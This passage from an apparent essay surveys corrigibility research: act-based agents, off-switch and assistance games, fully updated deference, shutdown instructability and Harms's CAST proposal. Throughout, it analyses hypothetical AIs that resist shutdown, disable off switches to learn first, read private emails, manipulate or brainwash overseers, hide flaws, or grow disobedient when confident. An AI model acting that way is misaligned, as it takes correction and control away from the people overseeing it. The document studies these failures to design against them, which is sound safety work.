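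Jeremy Gillen presses that concession in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that their ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests let them find and fix leaks and drag, but after that they learn nothing more from the tests and need a theory of waves, salt and metal fatigue. For an AI, the storm corresponds to its state after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. A corrigible AI would gladly report any fault it knew about, but like its developers, it can only speculate about how it will change.

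Gillen concludes that this route is almost certain to fail. He bases this on imagining faults that would pass every available test, and he admits that doing so could exaggerate the danger. But he identifies a real gap in Christiano's argument, which is that the basin depends on people and AIs noticing errors, so it provides no correction for errors that nobody can see.

### What Hugh would want if he thought about it

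In the comments on his 2019 essay *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano explained that by "short-term preferences" he meant short-term preferences on reflection. These are roughly what Hugh would want to happen in the near future if he had a long time to think about it, rather than whatever he happens to want at the moment.

A chess player glances at the board and wants to castle. Her long-term preference is to win the game. Her short-term preference on reflection is the move she would choose after a week of analysis with a strong computer. This preference is still about a single move, but that move is the right one because it gives her the best chance of winning thirty moves later. In *Act based agents*, Christiano uses chess to show how preferences range from the short term to the long term. A player may have preferences about castling, keeping a bishop, winning, the respect a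 win would bring her research team, and living a fulfilling life.

Reflection therefore makes long-term consequences matter again. Christiano accepts that he would rank near-term events largely by their later consequences. He has little choice, because an AI that ignored those consequences would conclude that people want to live on sweets, a problem that the researcher Abram Demski raised in a question. The agent still picks only one move at a time, so it has no plan to defend, and if the player decides to stop and go to lunch, it can help her do that. But an agent that found the best move every time would play exactly like one that wanted to win. Christiano says the distinction between short and long horizons matters little for an agent that estimates preferences perfectly, and is mostly useful for thinking about agents that estimate them imperfectly.

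Reflection also complicates shutdown. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI might decide, rightly or wrongly, that on reflection he would want it to keep running, and then resist when he physically tried to turn it off. Christiano agreed that an act-based agent is corrigible only if people's reflective preferences favour corrigibility. He expects an agent that understands people well enough to be right on average when it decides that those preferences don't favour corrigibility. But he added that developers may want to enforce corrigibility always, in case something goes wrong.

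Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's scheme for training such agents) points out that an AI can learn correctly that its user wants to be able to correct it and still resist, because it has extrapolated the user's "actual" preferences badly or because those preferences really don't include corrigibility. This weakens the third premise. It is easy to predict that Hugh wants the off button to work today, but the agent follows what he would want after long reflection, which is much harder to predict. Developers could enforce corrigibility regardless, but then the limit would no longer follow from helpfulness, and they could impose the same rule on a benevolent AI.

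Another option is to keep the reflection short. Christiano warns in *Approval directed agents* that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that he was living in a simulation. Hugh's answer after a few hours of thought would be easier to predict and less likely to be strange, but an agent that relied on it would also be less wise.

### Power on the principal's behalf

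Christiano includes acquiring resources among the kinds of help he wants from an agent. In the 2019 discussion, he gave "Make me money" as an example of a short-term preference, along with a request that the user remain in control of the company and its profits. He thought it would be even better to ask for flexible influence that the user could use for any purpose.

He wants this because other people may build AIs that seek power for themselves. The strategy-stealing assumption, a term borrowed from game theory, is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would give them about as much influence. For the assumption to hold, people need AIs that are as good at gathering power as the AIs they compete with.

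An agent like this is bounded in whom it serves and in who judges its work, but it takes on its principal's ambitions. It has most of the instrumental goals that people fear in a misaligned AI, and it has them because its principal asked for them. The principal keeps control of the results, which matters enormously to the principal but may matter very little to a competitor the agent drives out of business, or to a country whose government the principal can now buy.

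Wei Dai accused Christiano of using "preferences" ambiguously. When Christiano argued that act-based agents were safe, he seemed to mean narrow preferences, such as wanting to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. When he argued that the agents could compete, he meant preferences as broad as acquiring influence. Christiano replied that the narrow systems were components for use in training, and that the AI that people finally deployed would know far more about which resources were useful. He admitted that an earlier essay had used "narrow" for what he now called "short-term", but doubted that the confusion hid an important problem.

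Wei Dai's deeper point still holds after the clarification. People make mistakes in pursuing their goals, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that works out what they really want and plans for it with superhuman skill. The difference will be largest when hostile AIs are ready to exploit every error. Christiano had ruled out the more ambitious approach. He wrote that an AI which first infers a user's values and then works out which behaviour is best according to them is "never going to be robustly corrigible", even with a very good model of the user and very mild optimization. He wants the AI to win influence for Hugh and leave Hugh to decide how to use it. Competition will make that division of labour harder to maintain, since Hugh takes longer to decide than an AI does.

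### Approval is still a quantity to maximize

Arthur maximizes the expected rating of his next action, which is a different kind of quantity from the number of filled cauldrons or the length of Alice's life. More money wouldn't raise Hugh's rating of that action unless Hugh approved of Arthur getting the money. But a maximizer exploits flaws in whatever it maximizes, and ratings can have serious flaws.

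In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh would rate the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. The ratings need to reflect how bad a collapse would be. For example, Hugh might give 1 for crossing safely, 0 for crossing a bridge that falls, and 0.995 for staying put. Arthur would then stay put, because the expected rating for crossing is still only 0.99.

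Hugh may also rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and an agent that searches widely for high ratings will tend to find such actions. Christiano's remedy is to base the steps of Arthur's thinking on Hugh's approval as well, so that Arthur would look for errors in Hugh's ratings only if Hugh approved of looking for them. A commenter on *Corrigibility* suggested that Arthur should also consider fewer options, because each extra option is another chance to overestimate Hugh's approval. Statisticians similarly demand stronger evidence when they test many hypotheses at once.

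Another commenter raised a problem that better ratings for single actions wouldn't solve. Each step in a long series might be preferable to the alternatives at the time, but the series might still end in a state that nobody would have chosen at the start. This is more likely if the steps also change Hugh, because the earlier steps would then influence which later ones he approves.

### Later verdicts and present standards

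In March 2026 Byrnes tried to keep Christiano's idea but drop the training scheme that came with it, which he thinks would never work well. His essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, builds on a 2018 discussion by Demski and starts with a simpler problem. An agent that maximizes the output of a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, can get the highest output by editing the formula. Designers can prevent this by having the agent score its plans with its current formula. A plan to edit the formula then usually scores badly, because the edit doesn't bring about what the current formula rewards.

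Human approval has the same structure. An agent that maximizes a person's eventual verdict has a reason to deceive or brainwash her, since that could make the verdict more favorable. An agent that judges its plans by her present standards doesn't, because she would be appalled by such a plan now. Suppose an assistant's goal is for Alice to be pleased with her hotel at the end of the week. It could find her a quiet room or spend the week persuading her that motorway noise is restful. Either plan might leave her pleased on Friday, but if she were asked about both on Monday, before either began, she would approve only of the quiet room.

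Byrnes thinks people already work a little like this. Suppose Alex takes pride in being honest, partly because he greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and he could win it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being disgusted by it, so the plan feels bad and he is inclined to drop it, even if he is certain it would win the real Hugh's approval. Byrnes adds that other motives could still outweigh this one, and Alex might cheat after all.

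The analogy shows that a generally intelligent mind can have this kind of motive, which makes Christiano's proposal more credible. It doesn't show how to build such a mind or how strong the motive would be in an AI that nobody could catch misbehaving.

One is that the AI needs a stand-in for the human. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and useful AI systems would consider billions or trillions. No real overseer could inspect them all, and the plans would be written in terms that people can't read. The AI therefore has to learn an imitation of its overseer, which may be wrong. Gillen lists some ways this imagined overseer can fail. If it is vague, the AI can easily win arguments against it. If the AI consults it only when it seems to know more than the AI does, the imagined overseer eventually becomes irrelevant. If it is very detailed, the AI knows its blind spots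 and can avoid whatever it would notice.

The other problem is the overseer's ignorance. An AI inventing new technology might consider a plan that depends on physics its overseer has never heard of. A faithful imitation of the overseer can't tell whether the plan is good. If the imitation rejects everything it can't understand, the AI gives up much of its ability, and if it approves such plans anyway, it no longer protects anyone. Christiano hoped to deal with this by giving the overseer better tools and AI assistants, so that people's judgement would grow along with the systems they oversee. Byrnes doesn't believe those methods would work, and he says he doesn't know whether his own version leads to safe AI.

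Byrnes had become less hopeful about helpful assistants by July 2026, when he published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. An AI that learns from a particular person's approval will probably learn to *seem* honest before it learns to be honest, because the person reacts to how honest it seems. He fears that a motive to win immediate approval leads to flattery and a motive to win eventual approval leads to brainwashing. Pride in being helpful might avoid both problems, but people don't usually call someone helpful who keeps insisting that they are wrong, so the AI could still tell them what they want to hear. Byrnes thinks some virtuous motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if developers set them up correctly. He now ranks Christiano's kind of corrigibility below an AI that takes pride in finding out the truth and explaining it to people. This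 is his judgement about a speculative kind of AI, and he expects his preferred plan to fail too.

In Byrnes's reconstruction, the imagined judge need not be the AI's principal. He points out that people can take pride in acting in ways Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, and nobody can gain by manipulating either of them. A benevolent AI could likewise test its plans against the standards of a decent public servant who thinks it wrong to run other people's lives. This would give it much the same protection against the temptation to manipulate people, but it would still go wrong if the imagined judge was mistaken or ignorant.

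A real principal can at least object when the imitation of her is wrong. But Wei Dai notes in his list that an AI built on Christiano's plan would try to satisfy a mixture of preferences from the user, the developer and perhaps the police, and that calling it "corrigible to the user" is therefore misleading. Alice could tell her assistant to cancel the room, but she probably couldn't change how it decides what she wants.

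## The assistance game and the pressure from inferred wishes

Christiano's act-based agent accepts correction because it predicts that its overseer wants it to. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, hoped to get a similar result from an AI that wants what its principal wants but isn't sure what that is. Such an AI can learn something about its principal's wishes from an instruction to stop, so it has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even if nobody has told it that people want to be able to switch it off.

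### Two players with one score

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models help as a game between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both players get the same score, which depends on the human's reward function. She knows this function, while the robot starts with a range of guesses about it and improves them by watching what she does. The robot doesn't take on her desires as its own. If it sees her reach for coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.

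Because the human and the robot share a score, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.48 to her and a staple 0.52. Working alone, she would make two staples. But a robot that saw this might conclude that she cared mostly about staples and make 90 of them, which would be worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot can infer that she wants a mixture and make 50 of each, which would be worth 50.

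The assistance game limits whom the robot serves, but it doesn't limit how far ahead the robot looks or give it a point at which to stop. The human's reward function can cover everything she cares about for the rest of her life, and a robot that knew the function exactly would simply maximize it. If the robot leaves decisions to her, it does so because it is uncertain about that function.

### Booking, doing nothing or asking

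*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, applies this idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling the human its plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which Alice's assistant is considering booking her an expensive hotel. The assistant believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from -40 to 60. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, Alice approves if the hotel would be good for her and declines otherwise. The assistant expects her to approve with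 60% probability, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because asking avoids the 40% chance of a bad booking, which would be worth -20 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always chooses what is best for her, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could help or harm her. Even a confident robot will defer. In another of Neth's examples, the assistant thinks the booking is worth between -10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that Alice would benefit. It still asks, because the expected value of asking is 40.5 and that of booking is 40.

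For the result to hold, the human's choice must depend on what is good for her. If lightning struck the off switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off and would have no reason to leave the switch exposed. The robot must also aim to serve her. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an AI to optimize a human's utility is itself a difficult open problem.

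### What the assistant does when it knows Alice better

To extend Russell's example, suppose the assistant studies Alice's past trips and concludes that the booking is worth between 5 and 15 to her. Booking is still worth 10 on average, but asking is now worth 10 too, because the assistant expects her to approve every time. It no longer has a reason to prefer asking, and if asking took even a minute of her time, it would book without asking.

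Suppose Alice errs one time in ten, refusing a hotel that would be good for her or accepting one that would be bad. With the narrow range, asking is worth 9, so the assistant books without asking. With the wide range and the same error rate, asking is worth 15.4. Alice approves a good hotel with probability 0.54 (worth 30 on average) and a bad one with probability 0.04 (worth −20 on average). Booking is still worth 10, so the assistant asks. The table also includes Neth's more confident assistant for comparison.

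| Assistant's estimate of the booking's value | Booking without asking | Asking, if Alice never errs | Asking, if she errs one time in ten | Error rate above which the assistant stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 15.4 | about 31% |
| -10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 36.4 | about 1.2% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

With the narrow range, the assistant has ruled out every possibility in which the hotel is bad for Alice. If she says no, it can only conclude that she made a mistake, although the same answer would have been useful evidence a week earlier.

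Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that deference depends on human judgement as well as on the robot's uncertainty. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of deferring, Δ:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

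Here π is the probability that the human lets the robot act, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action becomes better for her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore gains more from deferring when it is less certain and when her decisions follow her interests more closely. It gains less when its best guess is strongly for or against the action, because it would then expect to lose more by being overruled.

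Developers might try to keep the robot uncertain on purpose. But the paper also finds that a robot with more doubt than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A hotel assistant that could never rule anything out would keep asking Alice about rooms she obviously wouldn't want.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares, over many decisions, a robot that always follows orders with one that uses those orders to infer what the human wants and then acts on its best estimate. If the human sometimes gives poor orders, the robot with the best possible estimate does better for her than the obedient one. In the paper's simulations, in which a person repeatedly chooses among ten actions, a robot that learns this way becomes less obedient over time, until it follows an order only when the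 order is the best one available. The researchers don't treat this as a fault, because the robot serves her better by disobeying in these cases if its model of her is right.

### Fully updated deference

Expecting to learn the right goal can give an assistant a reason to avoid shutdown before it has learned anything. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on an AI alignment website, describes an AI that is unsure which of several goals is right. When its programmers reach for the off switch, it takes this as evidence that it is pursuing the wrong goal. If it had to choose at once, it might do best to shut down and let them pursue the right one. But it may be able to avoid shutdown, learn which goal is right by observing people, and pursue it itself. If it is much more capable than the programmers, it will expect better results from this than from shutting down.

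The hotel example illustrates this too. Suppose the assistant has the wide range of -40 to 60 and could block Alice's cancellation, read her old emails until it knows exactly how much she would enjoy the hotel, and keep the booking only if she would benefit. This plan is worth 18, while asking an Alice who errs one time in ten is worth 15.4. So even a very uncertain assistant has a reason to take the decision away from her, and a use for more time and access to her private correspondence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated this in their conclusion. Their robot can learn about the human's wishes only from her use of the switch, and they warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that deference then depends on where the agent can get its information as well as on how well calibrated it is.

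If an AI expects that its learning will eventually lead it to want to run things without interference, it has a reason to protect that future now. It may therefore resist shutdown while it still has much to learn about what people want.

Building an AI that believes it can't learn the right goal from observation might prevent this, but Arbital explains why that belief is hard to combine with deference. The AI defers to people because it thinks their behaviour reflects what is good, so if it thought it could learn nothing about what is good by watching them, it would have no reason to defer.

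### Does it matter if the assistant is right?

Under the assistance game's scoring, an assistant benefits Alice if it reads her emails and chooses perfectly for her, even if she wanted to choose for herself, because that wish isn't yet in the calculation. The main fear about fully updated deference is that the AI will finish learning and still be wrong.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example much like the happiness-seeking AI that switched from an opiate to a stimulant. In the post, an AI has somehow concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them what their favourite colour is and carries on.

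The post also reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected that the AI could be certain of something so terrible only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. A properly designed AI would start with a broad range of possibilities and narrow it gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. It would even ask before continuing to observe unless it was sure that observing was harmless. He also argued that small errors needn't be disastrous. If the AI optimized something that gave people 99.9% of what the right goal would give them, they would probably still do far better than they could alone.

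Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop asking, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of collecting it. It will then act on the average of the possibilities that remain. He thinks that for any learning rule anyone can currently write down, this average would be so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. With a perfect rule, we would never need to stop the AI, but if the designers had left out one line, the AI wouldn't let them add it. *Astral Codex Ten* suggests that the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

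A defender of uncertainty about goals can go further than Russell. Suppose an AI refuses to shut down because it expects to do better than people could. If the range of possible goals it started with includes the right one, then either the AI is right and people would lose by shutting it down, or it has misread the evidence, which a more capable AI should do less often. If the range excludes the right goal, it was badly specified, which would also cause trouble for other approaches. On this view, fully updated deference isn't a separate problem. There may still be a practical problem, because competition could reward AIs more for acting effectively than for keeping an accurate sense of what they don't know.

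This defence works if someone can supply a good enough initial range of possible goals and a good enough way of learning from human behaviour. But many researchers want corrigibility because they doubt that anyone can. They hope to be able to switch an AI off after it has misunderstood them, which is when uncertainty about goals offers the least protection. Such uncertainty may be more useful as a stopgap. If models of human psychology improve as quickly as AI does, people might always have an estimate of human wishes that is good enough for the systems in use at the time.

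Some formal evidence already shows what happens when the range is wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which an error in the AI's model of possible rewards removes its reason to follow a shutdown command. He prefers systems whose obedience depends on one small, verified component instead of a whole model of human wishes. Milli and colleagues find that a robot becomes less obedient than it should be if its model omits something the human cares about. If the model includes extra things she doesn't care about, the robot becomes more obedient than necessary but still serves her better than one that follows every order. They conclude that designers should err towards richer models and more obedience. Alice is much better off with an assistant that wrongly considers whether she minds the colour of the curtains than with one that cannot take motorway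 noise into account.

### When asking stops paying

Neth's objection applies even if the right goal is among those the assistant considers possible. The assistant that is 90% confident in the hotel gains only half a point by asking, so it stops asking if it thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer will mislead it. She might lie, deceive herself, or be misheard over a bad phone line. A designer could tell the assistant to ignore these possibilities, but it would then understand people poorly. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a case in which a sufficiently confident assistant won't ask.

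He adds that an assistant may value information and still not defer. With a 2% error rate, the confident assistant is willing to hear what Alice thinks, but her answer is worth nothing to it because it will book the hotel whatever she says. Deferring would leave it worse off, because it would then have to accept her refusal.

Some AIs might prefer not to receive information from a human, even when it is free. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Updating correctly also takes so much computation that real systems will at best approximate it, and a sensible AI would know this about itself. Neth concludes that researchers who want to prove that an AI will defer must make either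 strong assumptions that real systems may not satisfy or weak ones from which they can't prove much.

Neth accepts that an AI with reasonable beliefs might be right to ignore some answers. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from getting the reward function exactly right, and they may now have to get the AI's initial beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. A rare failure could also be very harmful. In another example Neth borrows from Russell, an AI is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and it carries out the plan without asking.

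An AI can also mistake human indecision for error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who can't rank two options but have to pick one, as often happens when companies collect preferences for training language models. Such a person may choose one option today and the other tomorrow, and an AI that assumes she always has a ranking will conclude that she is unreliable. If Alice can't decide between a quiet hotel and a sociable one, her assistant could take her hesitation as a reason to consult her less. The paper proposes letting people say that they can't compare the options.

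*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues in which an AI with the right goal resists shutdown because it knows things that the human doesn't. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reports that telling the human more can make the AI in the same model less willing to wait for her.

### Alice's wish to decide for herself

So far, the assistant has counted only how much Alice would enjoy the hotel. The case for helpfulness also relies on her wish to stay in charge of her own life, and a good model of her would include that wish. As a second illustrative extension of the example, suppose making the decision herself is worth 2 to Alice, which she loses if the assistant books without asking. With the narrow range of 5 to 15, the value of booking falls from 10 to 8, while asking is still worth 9 if she errs one time in ten. The assistant now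 asks, even though it has almost nothing to learn about the hotel.

This supports Christiano's view that a preference for control can produce deference without relying on ignorance. But suppose the stakes are a hundred times higher, so the decision is worth 1,000 on average, while Alice's wish to make it herself is still worth 2. Acting without her is worth 998, and asking is worth 900 because her errors now lose 100 of the value, so the assistant acts. At this error rate, and with her wish worth 2, the assistant asks only when the decision is worth less than 20 on average.

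People may care more about controlling important decisions than trivial ones. If Alice's wish also grew a hundredfold, to 200, acting would be worth 800 and the assistant would still ask. It would stop asking only if it thought she erred more than one time in five. This puts her in a much better position, but it depends on how reliable the assistant thinks she is. As AIs take on decisions that their principals understand less well, the AIs will expect the principals to make more errors. A wish for control that was strong enough to keep an assistant asking about hotels may be too weak to keep it asking about medicine or investment.

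Suppose instead that the assistant treats Alice's right to decide as a constraint, so that it never considers booking without her approval. It then compares only asking, worth 900, with doing nothing, worth 0. Higher stakes can't outweigh her right to decide, because the assistant never weighs one against the other. But in the high-stakes case, with her wish still worth 2, Alice can expect to be 98 points worse off by her own standards than if the assistant had booked without asking.

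Benavoli and colleagues propose a constraint of this kind for shutdown. They give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, meaning that the AI compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can then make up for evading shutdown. They argue that an ordinary utility function can't guarantee this, because if obedience and the task both have finite value, a large enough benefit elsewhere will outweigh the penalty for disobedience.

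Finite weights are enough if the task's value has an upper limit. If no booking could be worth more than 1,000 to Alice, the assistant would never override a wish worth more than that. Nayebi's design works roughly like this. It scores an AI separately on deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little irreversible impact and doing its task. The task's value is capped, and the weights are far enough apart that the AI can't justify refusing to defer by doing well on everything else. Nayebi proves that in a one-step off-switch game, the best policy for such an AI is always to wait for the human, whatever either of them knows and however unreliable she is. For longer tasks, he proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, provided the AI learns each score accurately enough.

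This protection doesn't depend on helpfulness, because developers enforce it regardless of what the principal wants. A benevolent AI could therefore have it too. But an AI that needs Alice's approval still has a reason not to mention the motorway. Nayebi's measure of truthfulness wouldn't prevent this, because it requires only that the AI's statements be true.

### A definition that includes the human

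Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, deal with this by defining control in terms of the AI and the human together. They call an AI *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: it shuts down whenever the human asks, and so do any other agents it has created.
- Vigilance: it ensures that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she could expect to be better off without it. She may also ask when she doesn't need to.
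- Caution: shutting it down wouldn't be expected to leave her below a neutral level of wellbeing.

Without the condition of caution, an AI could obey every instruction and still protect itself by becoming indispensable. Alice's assistant might cancel her old reservation before she has approved the new one. She could still switch it off, but she wouldn't, because then she would have nowhere to sleep.

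Carey and Everitt prove that an AI which meets all three conditions gives the human at least a neutral result on average. If letting it continue looks worse than stopping it, she stops it, and caution ensures that stopping is acceptable. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, which means that if the human's wishes changed and she still paid enough attention to know when to stop the AI, she would do at least as well with it running as by shutting it down.

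An AI could instead learn what the human values and shut down when that would be best for her, whether or not she asks. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment*. It needs less supervision and, combined with caution, gives her at least a neutral result on average. But it doesn't guarantee that she is in control. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates a user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, works out what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she asks. The chatbot shuts down whenever that would be best for her. But if she came to care only about having her instructions followed, it would score -1 by her new standards, while shutting it down would score 0.

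An assistance game can produce this kind of behaviour. In another of their examples, a person prefers one of three options, and manipulating her shifts her answer by one place. A value learner that believes it has the right model of this shift will manipulate her and then use the model to infer her preference from her answer. It scores more than 2/3 if the model is right and -2/3 if it is wrong. An AI that leaves her alone and does what she says scores 2/3 in either case. The value learner takes this risk for a small expected gain, and the person bears the loss if its model is wrong.

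Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned AI must sometimes let the human instruct it if the AI is cautious, reliably controls its own shutdown, and doesn't always shut down. The proof also assumes that whenever the human asks the AI to stop or fails to be vigilant, the AI is unsure whether she would be better off without it. Once the AI has learned enough to remove that doubt, the proof no longer applies. Shutdown instructability doesn't depend on the AI being unsure, so it requires the AI to obey even if it thinks it knows better.

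They also propose an algorithm that lets an AI pursue any goal, whether that is Alice's comfort or the good of everybody, as long as it satisfies the three conditions. If the goal is the good of everybody, someone would still have to decide whose request to stop counts and whose values to use in judging whether that person is vigilant.

The algorithm is hard to use because vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the human, and developers who could specify that would have little need for her instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, training the AI to explain the plan's consequences, and favouring small or reversible actions. They expect some of these methods to fall short because the definition they use requires vigilance to hold with certainty.

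Even a perfect solution would leave room for some kinds of manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, and she might still be better off letting it continue. Obedience is easier to specify because it doesn't depend on her values, but someone still has to define shutdown. Cutting the power to an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it would achieve little if the AI had already handed its work to other systems. Carey and Everitt would like shutdown to mean that the AI stops influencing the world and returns control to its user responsibly. Doing so may take time and skill.

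## Harms's proposal to make corrigibility the only goal

Carey and Everitt's algorithm lets an AI pursue any goal, as long as its user stays in control. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the goal itself is dangerous. In 2024 he published a series of essays on "Corrigibility as Singular Target" (CAST), arguing that developers should train an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. *0. CAST* introduces the series.

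In Harms's view, helpfulness isn't bounded enough. An AI that wants its principal, Alice, to have a good trip may one day have a reason to stop her from interfering with that. Harms's AI would care only about whether its principal can understand, correct and stop it.

### An amoral tool

Harms wants an agent that regards itself as a flawed tool and tries to give its principal the power to fix its flaws. If the principal asks for coffee, the agent checks that she wants it hot and black, that the cup won't burn her and that nobody will mind, and then brings the coffee. It prefers actions that she can see, understand and undo.

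Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, explain why an agent that cares only about being correctable would do ordinary tasks like fetching coffee. Their example is an order to draw cats, which they treat as an attempt to correct the agent's mistake of not drawing cats. Giving orders is one way the principal corrects the agent, so ignoring even one would take away some of her power.

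Their other examples show that the agent cares about little besides its principal's power to correct it. Suppose she tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry. An agent that gives the unexpired tins to a food bank fails the test, because it is pursuing another goal. An agent also fails if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. If the agent finds the fridge door open, it should close the door and tell her. She can easily warm the food up later if she left the door open on purpose, but she can't rescue spoiled food.

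Harms accepts that an agent whose only goal is corrigibility is amoral. If its principal told it to build a biological weapon, it would check repeatedly that she understood the consequences, and then it would build the weapon. A public chatbot could still refuse such requests from its users, because they wouldn't be its principal, and its principal would have told it to refuse.

### Why Harms rejects mixed goals

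Harms looks for goals that avoid instrumental convergence. He imagines Sleepy-Bot, an AI whose only goal is to switch itself off. It would probably do so however intelligent it became, since surviving would defeat its purpose. Sleepy-Bot is useless, but it shows that a goal can oppose the usual drive to survive. Harms hopes that corrigibility can also oppose that drive, in an agent that does useful work.

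Harms thinks an AI with almost any goal other than corrigibility will try to keep that goal from being changed. An AI that cares 60% about paperclips and 40% about staples might make only paperclips, but it would keep its interest in staples in case they became easier to get. If developers train an AI to value ethics and corrigibility equally, it will learn an approximation of ethics and may deceive them to protect it. Harms doesn't claim that this must happen. It depends on how much weight each goal has and which actions turn out to be worthwhile, and he would rather not rely on either.

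Harms has a similar objection to Christiano's act-based agent, which accepts correction because its overseer wants it to. Suppose the agent has learned to care slightly too much about happiness. Its overseer would like to know about the error, so the agent has a reason to reveal it. But correcting the error might make people less happy, which gives the agent a reason to hide it. Harms sees no guarantee that the agent will reveal it. An agent trained only for corrigibility might also turn out slightly wrong, but it would have no other goal to defend, and Harms hopes it would help its principal fix the error. This is his version of Christiano's basin of attraction.

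Even a safety rule can do harm if it becomes a goal of its own. In one of Harms's examples, a captain tells a spaceship's AI to shut down while it is repairing the life-support system. An AI with a separate goal of shutting down at once might stop without warning and leave the crew to suffocate. A corrigible AI would mention the life support and offer to put it back together first. Harms would still install physical switches that cut the power and would want the AI to protect people's ability to use them.

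Harms's argument challenges the ranked designs that Forethought and Nayebi favour, in which deference takes priority over other motives. A strict ranking protects the principal if the AI learns it accurately, and Harms doubts that current training is precise enough for that. But removing the other motives also removes a safeguard, because the agent he proposes would have no motive of its own to refuse if the principal ordered something terrible.

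### Cancer, dinner and exercise

Harms's agent would want its principal to be *able* to cure cancer if she chose to, but it would not itself want to cure cancer, even if it were completely sure that she wanted it cured. It assumes that large changes to the world are bad until she approves them, even changes she would welcome, so knowing her better doesn't give it permission to act.

Harms tried to measure this difference with the example of a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at -50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time, so her dinner is worth 44.5 to her on average. If somebody with random tastes gave the orders instead, it would be worth 13.3. Harms takes the gap, about 31, as her power. If the servants always brought what she ordered,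 her dinner would be worth 70 and her power would be about 57.

Now suppose the servants can read her face, and they bring pizza every night whatever she says. Her dinner is worth 80, the most it can be, but her power is zero because her orders no longer change anything. An assistant that only wanted her to enjoy dinner would copy these servants. Harms's agent would bring what she ordered, even though her dinner would be slightly worse.

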